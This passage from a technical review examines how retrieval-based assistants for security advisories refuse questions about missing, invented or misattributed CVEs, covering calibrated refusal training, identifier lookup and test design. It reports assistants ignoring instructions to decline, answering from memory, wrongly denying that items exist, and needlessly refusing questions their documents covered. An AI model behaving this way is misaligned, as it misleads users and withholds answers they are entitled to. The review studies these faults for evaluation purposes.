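- wrong answer: −1 − 0.5c²

A wrong answer with confidence 0.9 gets about −1.41, while one with confidence 0.3 gets about −1.05.

The reward for a refusal depends on how the model did in its other attempts at the same question. From the right and wrong answers among 32 attempts, the method estimates q, the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%, and sets

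refusal reward = 0.5 × (2q − 1)

If the model answered only four times and was right once, q is about 0.81 and each refusal scores 0.31. If it was right three of the four times, each refusal scores −0.31. The model therefore learns to refuse questions it usually gets wrong and attempt those it usually gets right.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and tested them on three question sets, with five Wikipedia passages per question. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 30.8%, from about 0.35 to 0.24. Of the answers the models gave, 68.7% were right for Llama, compared with 64.6% for TruthRL, and 65.2% were right for Qwen, compared with 60.3% for TruthRL.

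For Llama, much of that gain came from answering less. The published figures imply these averages per 100 questions:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthRL | 42 | 20 | 37 |
| Llama, CalibraRL | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 38 | 23 | 39 |
| Qwen, CalibraRL | 40 | 19 | 41 |

With λ = 1, the two versions of Llama score the same, and CalibraRL is ahead only if mistakes are penalized more heavily. For Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so it is better at any λ. But once λ exceeds about 2.5, refusing all of these questions would score higher than either version of either model.

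Trained confidence may also fail on unfamiliar questions. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested a classifier trained on one question set to predict when small models would be right. Its AUROC was 0.662 on that set and 0.546 on another. The average probability of the words in the answer, which needs no training, had AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.782 on the same two sets. CalibraRL starts from a similar measure, but its decisions did not always transfer either. After CalibraRL training on one trivia set, Llama gave more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA. Neither measure checks whether the documents support the answer, and a version number copied from the wrong advisory may well get a high probability.

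CalibraRL applies no explicit threshold after training, because the model itself generates either an answer or "I don't know". *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty produces only one balance between accuracy and coverage. A developer who later found that λ should be 10, or that fabricated questions were rarer than expected, would have to retrain the model or add a separate threshold to the program.

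## Self-checking assistants on vulnerability databases

A threshold's reliability depends on the questions used to test it, so the best evidence for an advisory assistant would come from a test on an advisory database. The test would give a self-reflective system answerable, out-of-domain and fabricated questions and report how often it refused each kind. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Security researchers have built assistants that check their own searches or answers, but the published tests use real vulnerabilities or attacks and mostly count correct answers.

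### A checker that always reaches a verdict

The closest system in design sorts security alerts. Pironti, Arena and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEN*, apply the Self-RAG idea to payloads, the pieces of text that a possible attacker sends to a website. Their system needs no special training, because it gets its judgments by prompting an open model, Qwen3 32B:

1. The model turns the payload into a search query of at most ten words.
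2. The program fetches the closest passages from guides to web attacks.
3. A judge, which is a separate call to a language model, labels the passages relevant or not relevant.
4. The program discards irrelevant passages, rewrites the query and searches again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. The model reads the payload with the remaining passages and gives a verdict, an explanation, a risk level and a confidence between 0 and 1.

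When the loop reaches its limit, the system gives a verdict based on whatever passages are left. The verdict must be "benign" or "malicious", so the model cannot abstain. Pironti and colleagues left out Self-RAG's checks on support and usefulness, and they have not yet evaluated the confidence value. They plan to test whether it matches real accuracy and then use it to flag doubtful verdicts for a human analyst.

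The judge's prompt also mixes two questions. The judge has to decide whether the passages would help to analyse the payload, but it must also answer "not relevant" if the payload is plain text, a common word or a simple HTML tag. For such harmless input, the judge should reject every passage, however often the program searches. This rule is a sort of out-of-domain detector, but the program responds to a rejection only by searching again.

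Pironti and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of attack, with 200 malicious and 200 benign payloads for each. Retrieval made little difference for two kinds, which the model already recognised almost perfectly. For the third, server-side template injection, accuracy was 84% with no documents, 89% with ordinary retrieval and 92% with the relevance judge. Adding the judge to ordinary retrieval produced about 12 more correct verdicts out of 400 in a single run, which could be chance. The full system still missed about 12 of the 200 attacks.

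No payload in this test referred to a nonexistent item, and the design would probably handle one badly. Under the judge's prompt, passages about related attack techniques count as relevant, which makes sense for recognising an attack. But a real Electron advisory would then also count as relevant to a question about the invented CVE-1900-48630.

An earlier assistant, *MoRSE* (2024), also searches again when a search fails. It has two retrieval systems, and the second runs only if the first finds no relevant documents. On the 300 CVE questions in its test, it beat general models such as GPT-4 by more than 10% for relevance and correctness. However, a near match from the first system could count as relevant and prevent the second from running.

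### A record that the search missed

*LLM-Assisted Proactive Threat Intelligence for Automated Reasoning* (Paul, Alemi and Macwan, 2025) came closer to testing refusal. Its assistant used GPT-4o with a vector search over 255,158 CVE records from the NVD and several related datasets. The prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain.

They tried two awkward inputs about CVE-2024-3273, a critical flaw in some D-Link storage devices. The first falsely called it low-severity, and the second asked vaguely about its "resolution". The database contained the record, but the search missed it both times. Each time, the assistant replied that the retrieved context had no information about the CVE and suggested checking the official database.

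The assistant was right to refuse because the retrieved text was insufficient, and it worded the refusals well because it did not suggest that the CVE didn't exist. But the database could have supplied the answer the user needed. When the researchers first searched for the CVE identifier alone and gave the assistant the result, it corrected the false claim and gave the severity score as 9.8 out of 10. Given the right record, it also answered the vague question, saying that D-Link no longer supports the devices, so owners should replace them.

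Another example in the paper shows the opposite error, although Paul and colleagues present it as a success. They asked for CVEs with high scores in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability. Without documents, GPT-4o declined because it had no current data. The assistant listed four CVEs "based on the retrieved context", with scores from 0.11 to 0.30.

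The highest-scoring of the four CVEs was at about the 97th percentile. With nearly 252,000 scored CVEs in the database, more than 7,000 others probably scored higher. One of them, at 0.61, appears elsewhere in the paper as a sample record. The passages the search found were relevant, since they contained EPSS scores, but a handful of passages can't show which scores in a database are the highest. Finding those requires a program that sorts the whole table. The assistant correctly refused to answer without the documents, but gave a misleading answer with them.

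All the CVEs that Paul and colleagues print are real, so the paper doesn't show how the assistant would treat an invented one. The two replies about CVE-2024-3273 are still useful evidence, because an invented number would put the model in much the same position, with no record in the text that matches the CVE in the question. The model declined both times, but two cases are very few.

### Why vulnerability records are hard to search

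The search in that assistant failed on a question that contained the exact identifier, and other studies suggest that this is common. *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* tested Llama 3 8B on 466 true-or-false statements about CVEs. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the system found the context:

| Context given to the model | Accuracy |
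|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Ordinary vector search | 57.6% |
| Vector and keyword search | 62.5% |
| The same, with a bonus for passages containing the CVE number | 72.7% |
| Hand-prepared context in a clean format | 82.8% |

The prompt allowed the model to answer "X" if it did not know, but without documents it answered "false" to all 466 statements. Its 59.2% accuracy is therefore the share of statements that were false. With ordinary vector search, it scored slightly lower. Matching the identifier brought the largest gain of any change to the search. Even with hand-prepared context, the model was wrong about one time in six, so finding the right record does not guarantee a correct answer.

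The researchers report that errors were especially common when the statement included a CVE number, but they give no breakdown. In their one worked example, the statement was that CVE-2024-5022 affects Firefox for iOS before version 126. The model answered "false", which the researchers counted as an error. They blamed messy formatting and suggested that the word "Focus" in the retrieved record had misled the model. But the record names Focus for iOS, a separate Mozilla browser, so "false" looks like the right answer. A sufficiency judge could also dismiss a one-word difference between product names.

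Neighbouring CVE numbers also make retrieval difficult. A vendor that reports several flaws on the same day often gets consecutive numbers and writes nearly identical descriptions, so an embedding model has little to distinguish the entries by. In *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for the poor accuracy of searches by CVE number.

The researchers also studied records that change. Over 30,000 of the more than 200,000 vulnerabilities from the past decade have had their records modified. They collected high-severity CVEs from before 2024 whose records changed during 2024, and asked models what had changed. They scored each search by context recall, the share of the claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports.

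A basic vector search had a context recall of 0.01, meaning it retrieved almost none of the information needed for a full answer. Zhou and colleagues then kept the text about each CVE together where possible, labeled it with the CVE number, and combined vector search with keyword search, giving the keyword score three quarters of the weight. Recall rose to 0.46, but the retrieved text still lacked more than half of the needed information.

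The other scores in this test show why checking an answer against its sources is not enough. With the basic search, GPT-4o mini's answers scored 0.70 for faithfulness, meaning that the retrieved text supported most of their claims, but only 0.28 for correctness. With the better search, faithfulness fell to 0.49 and correctness rose to 0.83. A system that used faithfulness as its confidence score would have assigned higher confidence to the less accurate answers from the basic search.

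Refusals may also have lowered the scores in this test. With the basic search, GPT-4o mini's answers scored only 0.01 for relevance to the questions. RAGAS, the open-source toolkit that provides this measure, normally gives evasive replies a zero, so the model may have declined nearly every question. That would have been the right response to such poor documents. Zhou and colleagues do not count refusals, and all their questions concern real CVEs.

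They also trained two small models to prefer the new version of a record to the old one. These models scored only about 0.25 for correctness with no documents, compared with 0.83 and 0.88 with the improved search, so they still needed to retrieve the record.

Zhou and colleagues cite another vulnerability assistant, ProveRAG, which critiques its own answers and traces them to websites and an official knowledge base. But it too was tested on real vulnerabilities (CVEs from 2024).

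Sometimes the answer is in a document that hardly resembles the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) paired 159 real GitHub advisories with the release notes announcing the fixes, and mixed them with 2,000 synthetic advisories. A question about a vulnerability resembles the advisory that discloses it much more than the release note, which the vendor wrote for a different purpose. A small embedding model succeeded on only 13.2% of the questions. A larger one did worse, at 6.9%, because it was better at matching the question to the disclosure.

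### Looking up the identifier first

A program can avoid most of these search problems when the question contains an identifier. In *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, a method that used a text pattern to extract the key term from each question succeeded on all 159 questions. They followed a fixed template, which made extraction easy, but a CVE number has a fixed format however the question is worded. Matching CVE numbers also improved results in the true-or-false test, and searching for the identifier alone corrected the failure on the D-Link question.

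The lookup should come before any model judgement, because it establishes whether a CVE exists, which a model can only estimate. *Sufficient Context* reports that its best rater labelled about 4 of 53 insufficient texts as sufficient. At that rate, a judge would let through 7 or 8 of every 100 questions about invented CVEs. A lookup in a complete list would stop all of them with very little computation. It would also make sufficiency easier to judge, because the remaining text would all be about the right vulnerability.

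The program should extract whole identifiers from both the question and the record and require them to be equal. The pattern in the true-or-false study accepts four to six digits after the year, but some identifiers have seven, such as CVE-2017-1000117, a flaw in the version-control program Git. Unless the program checks where the number ends, it would read this identifier as CVE-2017-100011. Searching for the identifier as a plain string causes a similar error, since "CVE-2026-5130" also occurs inside "CVE-2026-51302".

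It should then check two places, its own collection and the current CVE list:

| Own collection | Current CVE list | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Record found | Published | Pass the record to the sufficiency judge |
| Record found or not | Rejected | Report the rejection and the reason given |
| No record | Published | Fetch the public record, or refuse and link to it |
| No record | Reserved | Explain that the details are not yet public |
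| No record | No record | Refuse, repeat the number and ask the user to check it |
| Record found | No record | Use the advisory, but mention the discrepancy |

The case in the last row does occur. *Never Emitted* sampled 309 GitHub advisories, and the CVE programme's service could not find the identifiers for six of them, or about 2%. An assistant that treated the CVE list as the only authority would refuse to discuss these advisories even though it had them.

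The "Rejected" row has to override everything else in the record. Open WebUI cites CVE-2024-7959, which the vulnerability site BaseFortify marks as rejected on the same page as an AI-generated summary of how attackers can exploit it. The record still contained the old severity score and product fields, and the model summarised them accurately. A sufficiency judge could also overlook the rejection, because those fields contain everything needed to answer a question about the flaw.

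### What a lookup cannot catch

Many users describe a vulnerability without giving its CVE number. *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the example of someone asking which Red Hat updates fixed Log4Shell in JBoss, a Java application server. A search might return bug reports about ordinary log messages, or miss a fix that Red Hat published under another headline. A table of well-known names would convert "Log4Shell" to its CVE number, but it wouldn't help with "the bug where a long file name crashes the server".

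*HackerSignal* identifies two more reasons why such searches fail. A general description of an attack can fit many CVEs of the same type, and a question may mention a product version that the NVD description leaves out. In the first case, the assistant could list the candidates and ask which one the user means. An imaginary flaw described in words is harder to handle, because it will also resemble several real ones. The lack of an exact match is weak evidence that the flaw is imaginary, because even the best search model usually fails to rank the right record first.

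A lookup also doesn't verify the other claims in a question. Suppose a user mistypes a digit and asks, "Which Electron release fixes CVE-2024-3273?" The number exists, so the lookup succeeds, but the record is about D-Link storage devices. The program can compare the product, versions and severity in the question with those in the record. Where the wording is too loose for a program to compare, the sufficiency judge should check each assumption in the question, as the rater in *Sufficient Context* does. For the Electron question, a correction is more useful than a refusal, so the assistant should reply that CVE-2024-3273 is a D-Link vulnerability and suggest that the user check the number.

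Sometimes the database is wrong. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, examined 55 advisories from one GitHub account, including the invented SQLite reports. Fifty-four were fabricated, yet they had received CVE numbers, and some had severity scores as high as 9.8. According to one of them, CVE-2026-51303, SQLite 3.51.3 fixes a memory error in the file expr.c. Berger compared that release with the previous version and found no change to the file.

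An assistant asked which version fixes CVE-2026-51303 could find the exact advisory, correctly judge it sufficient and answer "3.51.3". Every check in the system would pass even though the flaw does not exist. Berger suggests looking for the CVE on the vendor's own security page, and SQLite's page lists none of these reports. A developer could add this check for vendors that keep a complete list. For other vendors it would cause false refusals, so a warning that the vendor has not confirmed the flaw is probably better.

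Outdated copies of the database are a more ordinary problem. The 2026 count by Segal and colleagues implies that a month-old copy of the reviewed GitHub advisories lacks roughly 1,200 entries, and it can also contain records that have since changed. Berger saw Red Hat lower its severity score for CVE-2026-51302 from 10.0 to 7.6 within a day. If the collection keeps both versions, a lookup by CVE number returns two contradictory records. The program should use the later one and give its date in the answer.

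### What fifty correct refusals prove

A developer who wants to know how an assistant handles invented CVEs will probably have to run the test. Even if the assistant refuses all 50 fabricated questions, its true failure rate could be well above zero, because a system that fails occasionally can pass a short test by luck.

If the system answers a fabricated question with probability p, the chance that it refuses all n questions in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

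(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, this gives p = 0.058. A system that wrongly answers 5.8% of fabricated questions would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. For larger tests, p is approximately 3/n, which gives 6% here.

| Result | Highest failure rate consistent with it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 correct | 78% |
| 10 of 10 correct | 26% |
| 50 of 50 correct | 5.8% |
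| 159 of 159 correct | 1.9% |
| 300 of 300 correct | 1.0% |

The first row shows how often Paul and colleagues' assistant declined to answer after its search missed the record. It covers only two questions, so even if they were a fair sample, the assistant could still answer most such questions wrongly. Based on the fourth row, the pattern extraction in *Controlling Authority Retrieval* probably fails on fewer than 2% of questions from the same template.

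A single failure, or 49 correct refusals out of 50, raises the limit from 5.8% to about 9.1%. Small tests are also poor at comparing systems. If one assistant refuses all 50 questions and another refuses 47, two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large by chance about 24% of the time.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent and resemble those that users will ask. Fifty questions that differ only in the CVE number don't meet these assumptions. If the program looks up identifiers, it will treat all 50 the same way, and the test will show little more than that the lookup works. It won't show how the program handles questions about imaginary flaws described in words.

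Mixing question types weakens the evidence too. If 25 of the 50 questions were about cooking and 25 about invented CVEs, the limit for each type would be 11.3%. The cooking questions are also much easier to refuse, so they could make the overall refusal rate look good even if the system answered many of the questions about invented CVEs.

A developer can build most of the sets from the database with little effort. Deleting some records from a copy of the collection leaves questions about them uncovered. Swapping the product names in real questions produces false claims about real CVEs, and advisories that list no fixed version supply questions whose documents are relevant but insufficient. Each set needs about 300 questions to bring the limit down to 1%. Someone also has to read the refusals as well as count them, because Jung and Gonen found false statements in about one in six of those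 they inspected. The test also needs a set of answerable questions to measure false refusals.

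## Questions with no answer in the collection: tests outside security

Researchers outside security have tested retrieval systems by asking questions that the collection cannot answer and counting how often the system refuses. Security advisory assistants still lack this kind of test. The simplest version uses questions on a different subject from the collection.

### Questions about another product

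In *From Issues to Insights*, Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that explains how the messaging platform Mattermost behaves. It retrieves from Mattermost's public issue tracker, which, like an advisory database, contains many technical notes about faults and fixes. They prompted the model to rely only on the retrieved issues and to acknowledge missing information.

The researchers then asked ten questions unrelated to Mattermost. Half were about neighbouring subjects, including rival products such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, and the rest were general knowledge. A language model judged how relevant the retrieved text was and how faithfully each answer kept to it:

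| Model | Faithfulness, Mattermost questions | Faithfulness, out-of-domain questions | Relevance of retrieved text, out-of-domain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Zephyr mostly answered from memory despite the instruction. It scored 0.63 for agreement with the reference answers, so many of its unsupported answers were true.

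The low relevance scores only mean that the judge found the retrieved passages irrelevant. Pöttgen and colleagues conclude that the search withheld context when it had nothing relevant, but they had set it to return 15 passages. The scores could still be useful, because relevance was at least 0.94 for the Mattermost questions. A program that checked relevance before answering and refused when the score was low would have stopped nearly all the out-of-domain questions, whichever model wrote the answers.

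The ranking of the models is rough because the test had only ten questions and the judge, Granite 3.1, was one of the five models under test. When the researchers shuffled the reference answers so that they no longer matched the questions, the judge still gave average scores of up to 0.23.

### Screening a question by its vector

Asking a language model to check relevance adds a call to every question. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, describe a much cheaper detector that needs only the question's vector. One version works like this:

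1. The program computes a vector for each document and finds the 200 directions in which these vectors vary most, a method called principal component analysis.
2. It keeps the few directions that best separate sample questions on the subject from sample questions on other subjects.
3. It projects the new question's vector q onto the chosen directions P, which gives a much shorter vector, q′ = qPᵀ.
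4. It finds the sample questions within a set distance of q′ and takes a majority vote of their labels. If there are none, it treats the question as out-of-domain.

On a collection about COVID-19 vaccines, this version classified 98.5% of test questions correctly when the off-topic ones came from other ordinary subjects, but only 76.1% on messages from a real attack on a vaccine chatbot. Several other methods scored almost the same, and the researchers note that most of the test questions fell outside the region these methods had learned. A detector that rejected everything would therefore probably have scored about as well.

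In a test of the whole system, they used 150 vaccine questions and 150 messages from the attack. They compared a classifier that uses the same kind of shortened vectors with a prompted GPT-4o:

| | Classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Attack messages caught | 48 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Vaccine questions wrongly rejected | 16 of 150 | 24 of 150 |
| Time per question | 26 microseconds | 3.2 seconds |

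The classifier let through about two thirds of the attack messages. Some of these may have deserved an answer, because Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found answerable questions among the raw attack messages and do not mention removing them from this sample.

An advisory assistant could use such a detector to reject the question about boiling an egg with very little computation. The detector would miss the question about the invented CVE-1900-48630, because that question is on topic.

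### Canaries in three commercial products

A harder test uses a collection that covers the question's subject but lacks the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* includes such a test, created by accident. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and uploaded the same documents to retrieval products from Google, OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai. When they checked the collection, they found that 18 documents lacked the answer to their question and that no other document supplied it. They kept these 18 questions as "knowledge-gap canaries".

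A canary is therefore an uncovered question with a document that is probably relevant but certainly insufficient, much like a question about a fix when the advisory names no fixed version. The researchers ran every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product:

| Product | Canary trials answered | Of those, correct | Accuracy on all answered questions | Share of all questions refused |
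|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53 of 54 | 33 | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 | 6 | 98.0% | 3.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 | 6 | 97.5% | 11.1% |

The products are almost equally accurate when they answer, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss the large difference in the canary column.

Scoring follows the cost rule with λ = 4, so a wrong answer gets −4 points. Any answer to a canary also gets −4, even if it is true, because a true answer must have come from the model's memory and not from the documents. Memory often works for public facts, but it can't supply facts about a company's private documents or a CVE published last week.

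These answers from memory were unreliable. Gemini got 20 of its 53 canary answers wrong (38%), compared with 70 wrong answers (about 2%) on the questions its documents covered. Even without the special rule for canaries, its 33 right and 20 wrong answers would have scored 33 − 4 × 20 = −47 points, while refusing all 53 would have scored 0.

Canaries made up 1.8% of the questions, so they barely affected the overall score. Gemini averaged 0.793 points per question, slightly ahead of CustomGPT.ai at 0.767, and fell behind it only when the researchers raised the penalty to 9. OpenAI's product came first at every penalty they tried. A developer who wants to know how a system handles missing facts should report the canary rate separately.

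The researchers looked for the cause in the products' records. Gemini's records showed attached passages for practically every request, and it almost always answered. CustomGPT.ai refused 289 times on questions that the collection did cover, and 258 of those refusals had no citations. The researchers conclude that the products follow opposite policies when the search finds little. That is plausible, but a refusal has nothing to cite, so missing citations don't prove that the search found nothing.

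Excluding the canaries, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's had passages attached. A check that only requires a citation would have caught almost none of these errors.

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the fewest canaries. They disclosed this, hid the products' names from the judges, and published their logs. The main contrast does not depend on their own product, since OpenAI's also answered far fewer canaries than Gemini. CustomGPT.ai answered three of the 18 canaries and OpenAI answered four, which is no evidence that either is more careful.

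The researchers told the Google and OpenAI products to decline when the documents held no answer, but discovered afterwards that this instruction had never reached CustomGPT.ai. Gemini answered 53 of the 54 canary trials despite being told to decline. It ran on a small, fast model with minimal reasoning, so Google's larger models may behave differently.

### Removing the source on purpose

Eighteen accidental gaps are a small test, but a developer can create as many as needed by deleting documents. Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, did this with 331 questions about Singapore government policies on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. They turned the source texts into question-and-answer pairs and dropped near-duplicates so that no pair would contain the answer to another pair's question. They then asked GPT-4o each question after removing its pair from the collection.

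Given the five most similar remaining pairs as context, GPT-4o refused 40% of the questions under an ordinary prompt and 61% when told to rely strictly on the context. Only a third of the answers it gave under the stricter prompt were at least partly correct.

The type of search also matters. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three general-knowledge sets. A model could search up to eight times, either with a mix of vector and keyword search or with exact keyword queries that it combined using AND, OR and NOT. These are the average results:

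| | Mixed search | Exact keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| Wrong answer | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Right answer despite the removal | 10.5% | 9.0% |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that when exact search repeatedly fails, the model gets a clear sign that the evidence is absent, whereas vector search keeps returning something similar. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits how basic vector search behaves. The right answers in the last row may have come from memory or from other passages that still contained the answer.

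Neither study reports whether the system would have answered the same questions correctly if the collection had contained the evidence, so a system that refused every question would get a perfect score.

### The same question with and without its source

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) add the missing control in *MuninAI*. Munin is an assistant that a research group can run on its own computers to answer questions from its papers. It searches in several rounds and reads whole papers, and its reading component must either quote a supporting sentence or report that it found none.

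One test used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that each depend on a single paper. The system received them twice, once with the full collection and once with a "shadow" copy that lacked the 49 source papers. It had no web access in either run, because it could otherwise have found the missing papers online.

| | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection: right answers | 32 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
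| Full collection: refusals | 15 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Shadow copy: refusals | 43 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Right at first, then refused | 28 of 32 | 24 of 27 | 16 of 20 |
| Right at first, still right | 1 of 32 | 2 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 3 of 32 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 20 |

The scorer did not classify the other two gpt-oss-20b replies.

Qwen3.8 refused 46 questions on the shadow copy, but it had also refused 21 questions when the source was available. The 27 questions it first answered correctly are therefore better evidence. Removing the paper turned 24 of those answers into refusals, so the system was responding to the loss of the evidence and not just refusing out of habit. The sample is small, however, and one wrong answer in 27 is compatible with a true rate of wrong answers of up to about 16%.

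The paired test also showed that an earlier version of Munin, during development, correctly refused only 20% of the questions whose source was missing. After an upgrade that included an explicit way to report that a paper was not in the collection, Munin correctly refused 66.7% of them. The assistant at the Advanced Photon Source lacked this option, as does any loop that can only search again or answer.

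The removal can be incomplete. The developers added a separate index of passages after designing the test, and it still contained the removed papers until somebody noticed. Fischer and colleagues now check before every run that all 49 papers are in the full collection and absent from the shadow copy.

### Real items newer than the collection

Deleting a document imitates the gaps that form naturally as a collection goes out of date. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested natural gaps with the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new items. Their collection held the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. They wrote 300 questions about facts from pages created after that date and 700 that the older pages could answer.

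One question was how many armor points "copper horse armor" provides. The game now includes this item and the answer is 4, but the older wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor for horses. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that the item was not recognised and would therefore provide 0 points. It then gave the figure for golden horse armor, in case the user had meant that.

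Thakur and colleagues call the second reply a "premise denial" and count it as an error, because an old wiki can't show that an item doesn't exist today.

They tested 27 models, some of them with extended reasoning both on and off, which made 40 configurations. These are the averages:

| | Correct refusals | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
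| Model judges the context and may search twice more | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The last row shows that self-reflection, in which the model judges its own evidence and searches again, lowered correct refusals by ten percentage points and barely improved accuracy. In one case, after one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube. With further searching, it found a passage about the Magma Cube and answered from that.

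The experiment doesn't show which part of the loop causes the drop. Simply retrieving ten passages instead of five also led to fewer correct refusals, and the model had to judge whether its context was sufficient, not whether to answer. Munin also searches repeatedly, but it refused most questions whose source was missing from the collection. This may be because it must quote a supporting sentence, but the two tests use different questions, and no one has compared the systems directly.

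Extended reasoning did not solve the problem either. When the models had no documents, it significantly lowered correct refusals for 8 of 13 models, mostly because they began to deny that the items existed. The prompt did not warn them that the game might contain newer items. An advisory assistant's prompt could state the date of its last update, but Thakur and colleagues did not test whether such a warning helps.

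### Papers that do not exist

Munin's other test is the closest parallel to an invented advisory. Fischer and colleagues asked about 100 papers that do not exist. They identified 80 by made-up DOIs, the standard identifiers for published papers, after checking that the official registry had no record of them. They described the other 20 by title and claim. The system could search the web and had to conclude that each paper did not exist.

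A program scored the replies, with no human or model as judge. It searched each reply for a set of refusal phrases and checked whether any DOI in it belonged to a real paper in the collection. Since the requested paper doesn't exist, citing a real one as the source is an error by definition.

Qwen3.6 refused 98 of the 100 questions, Qwen3.8 refused all 100, and gpt-oss-20b refused at least 72. Another 20 of gpt-oss-20b's replies were empty, which is a failure but not an invented answer. The researchers report that none of the three models falsely cited a paper in the collection. With only 100 questions, each model's true rate of false citations could still be as high as about 3%.

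This result is weaker than it appears because 13 of Qwen3.8's 100 refusals also cited a real paper from the collection, and the program counted them as correct because they contained a refusal phrase. The researchers read only four of these 13 to see whether the real paper was offered as further reading or as a substitute for the one requested. An advisory assistant could pass the same test even if it said it had no record of CVE-1900-48630 and then gave the fixed version from another Electron advisory.

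The 80 made-up DOIs may also test little more than a lookup, since Munin checks identifiers against its collection and outside registries without using a language model. The 20 descriptions are a better test of judgement. Qwen3.8 refused all of them, but with only 20 questions its true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

### A paired test for advisories

These tests measure different abilities. An out-of-domain question tests whether the system can detect that the question is outside the collection's subject, which a relevance check does fairly well. An uncovered question tests whether it can detect that a fact is missing from passages on the right subject. A fabricated question also tests whether it can detect a missing fact, but the item asked about has no record anywhere, and looking up its identifier can settle many of these cases.

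A high score on one kind of unanswerable question can hide a failure on another. A system that replies "this CVE does not exist" whenever it finds no match would get full marks on a test of invented CVE numbers, but it would also give that reply about every real vulnerability missing from its collection. A developer therefore needs to test both kinds of question together and count denials of existence separately from refusals.

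The paired design can do this for an advisory database. The developer starts with advisories that name a fixed version and asks about each one under three conditions:

| Collection | Question | Right reply | Errors to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy | Which version fixes CVE X? | The version in the advisory | A wrong version or a refusal |
| Copy without CVE X | Which version fixes CVE X? | The collection has no record of CVE X | Any version, or a claim that CVE X does not exist |
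| Complete copy | The same question with an unassigned number | The collection has no record of that number | Any version |

Only the advisories that the system answers correctly in the first condition should count towards the other two. If the system answers 80% of all the advisories correctly in the first condition, the developer needs to start with about 375 to have 300 left. Munin's 50 questions left only 20 to 32.

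Removing CVE X means removing every document that describes it. Besides the GitHub advisory, the collection may hold an NVD record, a vendor bulletin that covers thirty flaws, and release notes that announce the fix without giving the CVE number. A search for the identifier and its aliases will find most of these, but someone should also read the closest remaining passages for a sample of the questions. The unassigned numbers should be checked against the CVE list before each run, because some may have since been assigned to real vulnerabilities.

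The developer should run the test twice, first with the lookup in the current CVE list switched off and then with it on, much as Fischer and colleagues switch web access on and off. The first run measures the model's own judgement of the retrieved text, and the second measures the whole assistant, which should use the lookup to tell users whether the missing CVE is real.

In that second case, the assistant has almost the same evidence about a removed CVE as about an invented one, so it should refuse both about equally often. If it refuses invented CVEs more often, the model is probably answering some questions about removed ones from memory. Choosing vulnerabilities published after the model's training would reduce this effect, and an outdated collection is also most likely to lack those vulnerabilities.

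## Misleading evidence and needless refusals

A careful system can detect when an advisory is missing from the collection. It is harder to detect that a retrieved advisory is wrong or applies to something else, because the text still seems to answer the question. Making the system more cautious may help, but it may also refuse when it has the right advisory.

### The same question with four sets of evidence

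Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing and misleading evidence directly. The test used 1,000 general-knowledge questions, half from a set called Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. It ran three small open models (Phi-4 mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) without any extra training. Each model received five passages per question, under four conditions:

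- **Good:** all five passages support the answer, with repeats where there are too few.
- **Degraded:** three passages support the answer. The search ranked the other two highly, but they don't contain it.
- **Missing:** all five passages are near misses of that kind.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage now gives a wrong answer, and the other four are near misses.

The models should answer under the first two conditions and refuse under the last two.

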